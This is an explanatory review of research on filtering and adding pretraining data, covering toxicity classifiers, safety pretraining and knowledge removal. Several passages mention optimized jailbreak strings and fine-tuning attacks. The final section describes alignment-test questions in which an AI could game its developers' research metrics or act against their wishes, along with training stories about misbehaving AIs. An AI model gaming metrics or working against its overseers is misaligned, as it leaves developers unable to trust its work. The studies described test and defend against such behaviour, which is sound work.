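For each model or combination of methods, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 text samples. They let the continuations run to 100 tokens because the usual 20 often gave too little context to judge. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each sample as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure. A sample's human score was the share of its raters who called it toxic, excluding those who were unsure. Samples with high classifier scores had become rare, so the researchers oversampled them and weighted the averages to correct for this. The raters agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

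The filters lowered average human toxicity scores as well as average classifier scores, and the methods ranked in largely the same order on both. In a separate test with tweets as prompts, the strictest filter lowered the average human score from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in white-aligned English. Each of these averages comes from 100 samples, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

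Among continuations that the classifier scored above 0.75, however, human scores were much lower than the classifier's, and the gap widened as the methods became stronger. With the strongest methods, most of these continuations were false positives. One, which scored 0.90, described a beer "with a hint of spiciness". Another, which scored 0.95, advertised a double bass course that covers spiccato, a bowing technique. "Spiciness" and "spiccato" both begin with the letters of an ethnic slur, which may have caused the high scores.

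The correlation between Perspective's scores and the human scores fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.30 for the most strictly filtered one, and to 0.17 when the BERT classifier also screened the output. A narrower range of scores, which can lower a correlation, probably explains little of the drop, since the researchers aimed for the same mix of low and high scores in each setting. With PPLM alone, however, the correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.59.

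### Why a high score came to mean less

Most of this pattern follows from base rates. When toxic text becomes rare, false alarms on harmless text can make up most of the flags, even if the classifier rarely makes them. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model writes 10,000 texts, of which 500 are toxic, and that a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. A filter then cuts the toxic texts to 25. The last column shows the effect of a further change to the training data, which makes the model produce half as many of the harmless texts that the classifier would wrongly flag.

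| | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered, with fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 95 | 100 | 50 |
| All flags | 495 | 120 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 81% | 17% | 29% |

The first filter removes 95% of the toxic text, but the number of flags falls by only 76%. The metric therefore understates the improvement, even though most of the remaining flags are wrong. The retained effect is also undiminished. Toxic text falls by 4.75 percentage points and flags by 3.75, a ratio of about 1.27, which equals the slope across any set of models that differ only in how much toxic text they write. A high share of false positives therefore doesn't by itself mean that the metric has stopped predicting the outcome.

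The second change lowers the number of flags by 42% without removing any toxic text, so its retained effect is zero. Removing all 25 remaining toxic texts would lower the number of flags only from 120 to 100. From here on, the easiest way to improve the score is to make the model avoid harmless text that the classifier flags as toxic.

High Perspective API scores are easy to misread because of how the API computes them. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports from the API's documentation that the scores assume an even mix of toxic and harmless text. If a score of 0.75 were exactly right for that mix, a text with that score would be three times as likely to be toxic as harmless. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is toxic would be 14% in a collection where 5% of texts are toxic, and below 1% where 0.25% are. Real scores won't follow this calculation exactly,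 but it shows why a fixed cutoff can be informative for one model and nearly useless for another that produces less toxic text.

Welbl and colleagues found that many false positives mention minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and in 30.2% of such outputs from the most strictly filtered model. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. These shares can rise because other flagged text becomes rarer, but all other flagged text would have had to fall by about 90% for that alone to explain the figure for "gay". One of the researchers read 50 of these flagged outputs and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear.

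### What the filters cost

The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model's loss on C4, which measures how poorly it predicts held-out text, was about the same as that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%. Raters saw almost no difference in grammar or coherence, so readers of short samples would probably not have noticed the decline.

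This probably happened because the filter left out kinds of text that the model then had trouble predicting. The loss rose by 34% on the pages the classifier rated most toxic, but only 7% on those it rated least toxic. A shortage of text probably explains only part of the rise, since each model trained on about 77 million sequences and the smallest dataset still had 78 million pages.

Filtering also increased loss more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered model was worse at predicting those about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest of the four ethnic categories to predict, but its loss increased the most. Tweets in African-American English were already harder to predict than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. The classifier had scored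 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets.

Differences in loss can understate this kind of harm. Suppose a filter screens a model's output and lets even the worst text through with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Welbl and colleagues proved that for a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le -\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

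An output filter that let through only one in a hundred million texts about women would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.18 per token. The strictest training-data filter raised the loss on the least toxic pages by a similar amount, 0.17. A model with such an output filter would almost never write about women, yet its loss would be only slightly worse. The proof covers output filters, but the researchers expect similar problems with filters on training data.

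Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same imbalance with other methods. They applied four detoxification techniques to GPT-2, of which fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is the closest to a data filter. With PPLM, perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. With GeDi, which steers the output using a second, smaller model, the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on white-aligned English rose from about three to nearly 400 as they increased the steering to its strongest setting. GeDi at high strength makes GPT-2 bad at predicting text in general, so the direction of this result matters more than its size.

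Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labeled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for rudeness. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity.

How much text a group loses depends heavily on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web text and counted the sentences mentioning well-known people that each filter removed. Perspective API removed only about 0.1% of these sentences, with hardly any difference between men and women or between people of Western and post-colonial origin. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. The very low thresholds that Welbl and colleagues used thus explain much of the loss they measured.

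Word lists also stand out in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which audited four pretraining filters. Among sentences that at least one of these filters flagged, the sexual word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 99% of those mentioning Central Americans, while two trained classifiers flagged 8% and 0.4%. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers chose sentences on which automatic systems tended to disagree, so this is not a general false-positive rate.

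### Recognizing toxicity and producing it

Filtering can also make a model worse at recognizing toxic language. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and of the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources. They again used Perspective API both to filter the data for toxicity and to score the models' output. To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on datasets of hateful or offensive text and measured how well it distinguished toxic examples from harmless ones. The table shows their results for C4.

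| Pages removed | Pages kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Change in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | – |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2% |
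| Any word on a blocklist | 78.6% | 31.8% | 74.7% | −1.8% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92.2% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4% |

The models that wrote the least toxic text were also the worst at recognizing toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. The last row shows the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic pages and improved recognition. But most of the changes in recognition are small. On one of the four recognition tests, the scores for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points between the toxicity experiments and the quality experiments, so a change of one or two percent could be noise. The drop at the strictest threshold is less likely to be noise, since it reached 6.9 and 8.6 points on two tests.

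The strictest filter also lowered performance on general question answering by an average of 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that less training data may be responsible. But a quality filter that removed even more of C4 (54% of pages) raised the same average by 0.7%, so the kind of text removed must matter too.

Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble books, Wikipedia and similar sources, had the opposite effect on toxicity. They increased toxic generation at all four thresholds, by 7% to 11% on the average of three measures. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability rose from 41.8% to between 44.0% and 46.0%. Toxicity recognition improved by up to 1.8% at the three stricter thresholds, although a caption in the paper says it declined. Toxic generation may have increased partly because books score high on both quality and toxicity, since they are well edited but contain a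 lot of strong language and sexual content.

That explanation isn't complete, because removing the highest-quality pages also increased toxic generation, by 9.7%. All five comparisons use the same unfiltered model, so if it happened to score low on toxicity, all five filtered models would look worse. Still, a developer who chooses data for quality can't assume that toxicity will stay the same, and should measure both.

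### One classifier as filter and judge

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. They too warn that using the same classifier for both purposes hides its mistakes. The human ratings in the study by Welbl and colleagues show that at least part of the gain from such filtering is real, but they don't show how much of the measured gain comes from using the same classifier for both.

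The experiments of Longpre and colleagues give a rough idea of how well filtering works when it doesn't use the classifier that scores the output. Their blocklist removes any page containing one of a fixed set of words. With a similar amount of data, it achieved 85% of the Perspective filter's improvement on non-toxic prompts and 51% on toxic prompts. Perspective's remaining advantage could come from judging toxicity better or from being used both to filter the data and to score the output. Only human ratings of both models' output would separate these two explanations.

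*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) describes a different kind of filter, developed at the AI company Cohere. The researchers wrote short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as white supremacist slogans. They appended each statement to the opening of a web page and had a language model compute how likely the statement was to follow. If it was likely enough, the page became a candidate for removal. Perspective API would have missed most of the pages this method selected, yet models trained on the filtered data got lower toxicity scores from Perspective than models trained on unfiltered data.

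The same work shows that a filter can be useful even when most of the pages it selects for removal are harmless. Eleven Cohere staff labeled a sample of pages. Of those the filter proposed removing, 9.4% were harmful, 5.9% discussed or argued against harmful views, and 83% were harmless. Of those it proposed keeping, 0.7% were harmful, so harmful pages were about fourteen times as common among the proposed removals.

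Some newer methods still use the same classifier to guide training and to evaluate the resulting model. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used Detoxify, an open classifier, to pick examples of toxic text, estimated which training data made a model more likely to produce them, and scored the resulting models with Detoxify. Removing the 10% of training examples with the most influence lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Their method instead penalizes the model for predicting the 2% of tokens most responsible, and it reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten. They tested on prompts they hadn't used to find those tokens, which guards against fitting the prompts, but the method could still fit Detoxify's mistakes.

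A second classifier is a useful check, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, published for three competitions. The BERT classifier in the DeepMind study was also trained on labeled online comments. After the strictest training filter, which used Perspective, Perspective's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while the BERT classifier's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. But when the BERT classifier alone screened the output, its correlation rose to 0.62 and Perspective's still fell, to 0.35. A classifier's role as the filter therefore doesn't by itself explain whether its correlation with human ratings falls.

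### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not help users migrate to another service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February.

Jigsaw had also retrained the model over the years without labeling the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version and found 49% fewer toxic prompts. The same update changed the ranking of 37 models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. Thresholds don't carry over between studies either. Longpre and colleagues found that 39% of pages in their C4 data scored above 0.3, while Welbl and colleagues found that only 15% of theirs scored above 0.2. Longpre and colleagues started from a version of C4 without the original blocklist, but that list removes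 only 21% of pages, too few to explain the whole difference.

Replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective did. Open models such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition, but then results depend on the wording. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier with both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures.

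Some developers now train and publish their own toxicity classifiers. *Apertus*, for example, builds its classifiers on an existing multilingual model and trains them on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples. It then removes a fixed 5% of the text in each language, which avoids having to choose a threshold but takes out the same share whether a language has a lot of toxic text or very little. Anyone can inspect these classifiers and run the same version again years later. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that developers have often filtered with proprietary classifiers that outsiders can't examine, and that few studies have looked at how such filters change a model's behavior.

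Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to compare new classifiers with Perspective. But the archive has no scores for text that new models write. To find out whether a filter built in 2027 works better than those from 2021, researchers will have to score the old and new models' output with another classifier or ask people to read both.

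## Whether a cleaner base model gives a safer finished model

Removing toxic pages from the training data makes a base model write less toxic text, but most people only use models that have gone through post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that models trained on more toxic text were more toxic as base models but less toxic after post-training. In other experiments, both the base and finished models became safer, but the researchers had mostly added examples of good behavior rather than only removing bad text.

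### More toxic before post-training, less toxic after it

Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The training data for every version included the same amount of C4, the cleaned web text from the toxicity-filtering experiments. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds, using 20 to 26 billion tokens.

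To measure toxicity, they gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and scored the outputs from 0 to 100 with Perspective API. For supervised fine-tuning they used general-purpose instruction data, and for preference optimization they used UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers.

| Stage | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
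|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| After preference optimization | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |

On ToxiGen, adding the toxic data raised the base model's score by 8.10 points and lowered the score after preference optimization by 11.41. The retained effect is therefore

$$R = \frac{-11.41}{8.10} \approx -1.4$$

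On RealToxicityPrompts, removing the 4chan posts from the 10% mixture would improve the base model by 14.93 points but make the finished model 16.65 points worse. The ratio of finished-model improvement to base-model improvement is therefore about −1.1.

Supervised fine-tuning had a much weaker effect. The retained effects are −0.2 on ToxiGen and −0.15 on RealToxicityPrompts, based on differences of about two points between the finished models. Differences that small could be noise, since each mixture had two training runs. It is safer to conclude that supervised fine-tuning erased the base model's disadvantage than that it turned the disadvantage into an advantage.

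The reversal also depends on preference optimization having little effect on the clean model, whose RealToxicityPrompts score fell by 1.5 points, compared with 33 points for the model with 10% toxic data. UltraFeedback covers general answer quality, so the small drop may not be surprising. Post-training aimed at toxicity might have lowered the clean model's score further and narrowed or even closed the gap.

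Adding toxic data helped only up to a point. After preference optimization, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% 4chan text (26.88) and rose to 29.34 at 20%. The RealToxicityPrompts score was lowest at 10% (13.02) and rose to 15.97 at 20%. The base models became steadily more toxic on ToxiGen up to 20%, so between 15% and 20% the base and finished models both got worse, and the retained effect was positive. Someone who started with 20% 4chan text and filtered it out could therefore rely on the base model's ToxiGen score at first, but below about 15% that score would keep improving while the finished model's got worse.

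Far less than one-fifth of ordinary web text is toxic, so a developer who filters a typical web collection is working at the low end, where the relationship was negative. But the experiment doesn't quite match that developer's situation, because Li and colleagues added a large block of text from a single forum, while a web filter removes scattered pages of many kinds.

### Why toxic data might help

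Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. Networks often represent a concept as a direction in their internal activity, so that moving along the direction makes the concept more or less present. A model usually has more concepts than dimensions, and some directions must overlap. Pushing the model away from one concept then disturbs others. The researchers measure the entanglement of concept $i$, whose direction is the unit vector $v_i$, by its largest overlap with any other concept:

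$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A value of 0 means that the concept has its own direction, and 1 means that it shares a line with another concept. On this account, a model that has read little toxic text has no clearly separate direction for toxicity, so post-training can't suppress toxicity without damaging something else.

They first tested the idea on a tiny transformer with only four dimensions. Its training data came from three simple random processes with four states each, which gave it 12 features to represent. When $N$ features share $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement among them can't be lower than

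$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

which is 0.43 for 12 features in four dimensions. In practice the features averaged about 0.8. The researchers made one of the processes rare and then gradually brought it back, training the model ten times on each mixture. The rare features began with more entanglement than the others, and it fell to the ordinary level as they became more common. So frequency can affect entanglement, at least in a model this small.

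In the real models, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that distinguish toxic from harmless text using only a network's internal activity. They trained one for each of the 384 attention heads on 8,960 human-labeled ToxiGen texts, and compared the model trained with no 4chan text to the one trained with 25%. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the toxic-data model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), but more of its heads reached very high accuracy, and those heads matter most for controlling the model.

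Steering gives more direct support. The researchers shifted the activity of the 30 most useful heads away from toxicity while the model generated text. Weak steering lowered the 10% model's ToxiGen score to 16.25, and its loss on ordinary text was 2.65. The clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.82, and its loss rose to 2.88. The clean model therefore lost more of its general ability for a similar reduction in toxicity. Instructing the models to be respectful also worked better on the model trained on toxic text, which scored 29.07 on ToxiGen, compared with 32.12 for the clean model.

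It's less clear that the same mechanism explains the preference optimization results, since that method doesn't rely on a toxicity direction or on choosing particular heads. Recognition of toxic text also kept improving as the share of 4chan text rose, but steering worked best at 10%, so a better representation of toxicity can't fully explain the results. The model may instead have learned 4chan posts as a separate style because they are so distinctive, and post-training could then discard that style as a whole. In that case, the benefit might not carry over to toxic text that looks like the rest of the web.

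Perspective API scored the models at every stage. Nobody used it to choose the data, which avoids one problem with the filtering experiments, but any toxicity it tends to miss is still missed in both the base-model metric and the finished-model outcome. If post-training taught a model to express contempt politely, Perspective might score its text as less toxic. Human ratings of the finished models' text would help detect this.

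Toxic wording is also only one part of safety. Li and colleagues attacked their models with strings of characters automatically optimized to make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack worked on 80% of 200 requests with the clean model and 82% with the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. That 7.5-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so the advantage on toxic wording may not extend to harmful requests.

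### Adding good examples instead of removing bad ones

Maini and colleagues also changed the pretraining data and then measured models at several stages, but they changed the data differently. They rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 to explain the risks or the history. For example, a bare page about postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. Pages rated 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues, and then articles explaining why each request was wrong.

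The table gives the share of harmful prompts on which each 1.7-billion-parameter model produced harmful content. The last column shows this share after a little extra training on math problems. SafeBeam is a decoding method that looks one token ahead and discards the half of the continuations most likely to lead to the warning tag for unsafe text.

| Model | Base model | After safety tuning | After extra math training |
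|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The base-model rate of about 11% that Maini and colleagues emphasize reflects both the new data and SafeBeam. With ordinary sampling the rate was 28.8%, which is the better figure for judging the data alone.

Safety pretraining lowered the base-model rate by 15.3 points. After safety tuning, the two models differed by only 0.9 points, so almost none of the effect remained (a retained effect of 0.06). After the math training, they differed by 15.8 points, so all of it remained (1.03). The figure after safety tuning is closer to what users see when a company serves its model without letting anyone modify it, but the figure after the math training matters more if customers will train the model further.

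These ratios are rough, because the base models completed unfinished text while the tuned models answered direct requests. Post-training also differed slightly, because models pretrained on text with warning tags were fine-tuned on some tagged examples too.

Maini and colleagues separated the effect of filtering from that of the added text by building up the mixture in steps. They scored each version after the math training:

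| Training data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 23.0% |

(The paper's text gives the last figure as 20.0%, but its chart shows 23.0%.) Filtering alone made the model five points worse. All of the improvement came from text the researchers added, and much of it came from examples of an assistant refusing, which is the behavior the test rewards.

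Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, but the comparison doesn't test it directly. The comparison also provides little evidence about mild filtering. Keeping only pages rated 0 is the strictest filter possible on this scale, and the researchers made it stricter still by using the worse of two classifiers' ratings for each page. Removing only the pages rated 4 and 5 might have had a different effect.

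Labeling toxic text is another alternative to removing it, with mixed results. Li and colleagues tried an older method in which each training text is labeled with its toxicity score and the user prompts the model with a score of zero. Compared with the clean base model, this lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 22.02, but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.15 to 28.32.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, another group of Li and colleagues also add text to the pretraining data. They argue that safe documents alone don't guarantee a safe model, because a model could combine harmless pieces of knowledge into harmful behavior. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on text with short reflections inserted at regular intervals, each about the safety of the preceding text. The models became better at classifying text as safe or unsafe, and attacks on them, including attacks that train the model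 further, succeeded much less often.

### Whether the best recipe stays the best

A developer mostly needs a metric to rank recipes correctly, even if it gets the size of the improvement wrong. Sam and colleagues provide a small test of this. They introduced the interventions of Maini and colleagues at different points in a 600-billion-token pretraining run, training each model only on safe pages until then. They trained one model only on safe pages throughout.

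| Test | Safest starting point, ordinary sampling | Safest starting point, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After extra math training | 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
| Attack with optimized strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The base-model scores were a good guide to which recipes worked well for the instruction-tuned models, under both decoding methods. They were less reliable for predicting which recipes would stay safe after further training. Starting at 60% was one of the two best choices for the base model, so a developer who relied on that score alone could easily have chosen it, but it was no longer among the best after math training.

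With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four base models. This agrees with the comparison by Maini and colleagues, in which filtering also did poorly. However, Sam and colleagues didn't include a model trained on unfiltered text, so their experiment can't show whether filtering alone improves or worsens this metric.

Four recipes are too few to show that the rankings usually agree, and models that received the safety data earlier were also trained on more of it in total. The differences after instruction tuning are also hard to interpret because every model complied with only a few percent of the harmful requests.

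Sam and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish safe from unsafe text using the models' internal representations. The distinction was clearest in models trained with the safety data, including the warning tags, from the start. But with ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that got the data later, so, as with the 4chan models, the clearest internal distinction didn't always go with the safest behavior. The models that had the data from the start did respond best to SafeBeam, which relies on the model to recognize unsafe text.

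### A safer finished model from the same base model

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, with SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size. Both did well after the same safety post-training. After further training on math, SmolLM2's rate of harmful responses rose by 11.58 points, while SafeLM remained largely safe. The original experiment also favored the safety-pretrained model, but the standard model there deteriorated by about 37 points. The benefit of safety pretraining therefore seems to depend a lot on the details of later training.

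SafeLM was also much less capable than SmolLM2, averaging 27.42% on three tests of knowledge, common sense and math. Maini and colleagues had reported no loss of performance on general tasks, but they compared models they had pretrained in the same way. SmolLM2 may have had other advantages, so the safety data may not account for the whole gap.

Shang and colleagues then used SafeLM as a teacher for SmolLM2. SmolLM2 generated its own answers to safety prompts, and the researchers trained it to match SafeLM's next-token predictions at each point in those answers. After the same math training, SmolLM2's rate of harmful responses rose by 5.00 points instead of 11.58. The model averaged 48.20% on the capability tests.

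Both versions of SmolLM2 started from the same base model, so any base-model metric would have given them the same score. Yet one lost less than half as much of its safety as the other. Even a perfect measurement of the base model would therefore leave out the effect of better post-training.

### Knowledge is easier to follow through training

Filters that remove dangerous knowledge should be easier to evaluate. The metric tests for that knowledge in the base model, and the outcome is whether the finished model has it. Post-training is designed to change a model's behavior, but it normally teaches few new facts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, early 2026) describes post-training as mainly bringing out what a model has already learned.

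Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried this at Anthropic. They used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data with the same number of examples. On a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

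$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The drop is large compared with the reported uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score, but Chen and colleagues chose this filter and its threshold after comparing several on the same kind of test, so a fresh set of questions might show a somewhat smaller effect. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not decline significantly.

Their experiment also includes a proxy that failed before post-training began. To choose among six classification methods, they tested how well each one separated harmful from harmless documents written by an AI model. The best method, a classifier that prompted a large language model, had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96. A smaller classifier trained on labeled examples scored 0.94. But when the researchers filtered real pretraining data with the two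 together, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of the harmful material than a model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the smaller classifier alone worked better.

Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. The artificial harmful documents were answers to questions from the benchmark the researchers later gave the models, so the two tests matched about as closely as they could. Even so, a good score on the artificial documents didn't guarantee a useful filter. Knowledge metrics may transfer well from base to finished models, but a developer also has to find the right documents to remove.

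These models had no post-training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* includes post-training and uses medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within them. In one version of token removal, the model could still read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. The other version also replaced those tokens in the text with a placeholder.

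Their base-model metric was the loss on medical articles. They express the damage from filtering as how much training computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, an unfiltered model could match the placeholder version with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and the document-filtered version with about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford were wary of this metric. The filter directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens, so a high loss might exaggerate how much knowledge the model lacks. To check, they trained their largest models to answer questions and tested them again. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, but they did not do noticeably worse in other subjects. In free-form answers to health questions, the token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Document filtering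 had a milder effect, as the base-model metric had suggested.

The loss and the exam results have no common unit, so we can't calculate how much of the effect was retained. But the loss predicted the direction of the effect correctly, and token filtering beat document filtering both before and after instruction tuning. Further training didn't easily restore the knowledge either, and token filtering held up ten times better against fine-tuning attacks than a leading method for erasing knowledge after pretraining. According to the same study, *Deep Ignorance* found that document filtering had a similar tenfold advantage over safeguards added after pretraining in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

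Knowledge filtering also avoided the refusal problem that toxicity filtering can cause. Rathi and Radford report that models without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Perhaps a model can recognize a medical question from a few familiar words without knowing the answer. Telling an insult from a joke or a quotation takes more experience with insults, much of which a toxicity filter removes.

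A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still behave unsafely. It might try to help with a dangerous request and fail, or, if it can search the web, find what its training data left out. Filtering out that knowledge also wouldn't make the model less likely to deceive or insult someone. The metric is reliable here partly because the outcome it predicts is narrow.

### Which metrics kept their sign

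The studies with comparable numbers before and after post-training give these retained effects:

| Change to pretraining data | Base-model metric | Later training | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 10% 4chan text | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Supervised fine-tuning | −0.2 |
| Adding 10% 4chan text | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Preference optimization | −1.4 |
| Adding 10% 4chan text | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Supervised fine-tuning | −0.15 |
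| Adding 10% 4chan text | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Preference optimization | −1.1 |
| Safety pretraining | Harmful completions | Safety tuning | 0.06 |
| Safety pretraining | Harmful completions | Safety tuning, then math | 1.03 |

None of these studies estimates the slope $b$ across existing models, so we can't check the sizes of the effects against a prediction, but we can check their signs. If less toxic base models generally become less toxic assistants, $b$ is positive, and the toxicity metric predicted the wrong sign after preference optimization. The metric based on harmful completions predicted the right sign, though safety tuning hid nearly all of the difference until someone trained the model further. The effect on medical knowledge kept its sign after instruction tuning.

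The metric, the kind of data and the post-training all differ between the two experiments, and any of them could explain the opposite signs. Li and colleagues changed only how much bad text their models were trained on and used general post-training. Maini and colleagues put refusals into the pretraining data and then trained every model to refuse. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that harmful completions are a good metric and toxicity a bad one.

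In practice, however, the choice of metric can affect how a developer changes the training data. Removing toxic pages reliably improves a toxicity score, so a developer using that score has a reason to filter more, even where filtering makes the finished model harder to correct. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, the model trained only on safe pages had the worst base-model score for harmful completions under ordinary sampling. A developer using the harmful-completion score would have had a reason to add refusals and explanations to the data instead of relying on a stricter filter.

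## Training documents written from an alignment test

Adding refusals to pretraining data improved a safety score partly because the test rewards refusing. Tice and colleagues went further and wrote training documents from the questions in an alignment test. About 80% of the resulting improvement on that test remained after post-training. But when OpenAI trained a larger model on some of the same documents and gave it different tests, stories about well-behaved AIs led to much the same behavior as stories about misbehaving AIs.

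### The questions and the documents

Each question describes a situation in which an AI could gain something by acting against its developers' wishes. In one, the developers judge the AI's research by metrics it could easily game, and good scores would earn it more important work. The AI can either optimize for the metrics or do useful research and warn the team that the metrics are weak. The first option counts as misaligned.

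Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The 2,671 "Articles" questions came from blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid progress in AI. The other 1,503, the "Textbook" questions, came from ten chapters of an introductory textbook. Several other models then wrote news articles, lectures, plot summaries and similar documents in which an AI faces a situation from the Articles questions, makes a choice and explains why it rejected the alternative. They wrote no documents for the Textbook questions. The documents made up about 1% of a model's training text.

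To score a base model, the researchers told it that it was an AI, showed it a question with two lettered options, and recorded which letter it chose. They averaged over four wordings and both orders of the options, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, Articles | Misaligned choices, Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
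| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

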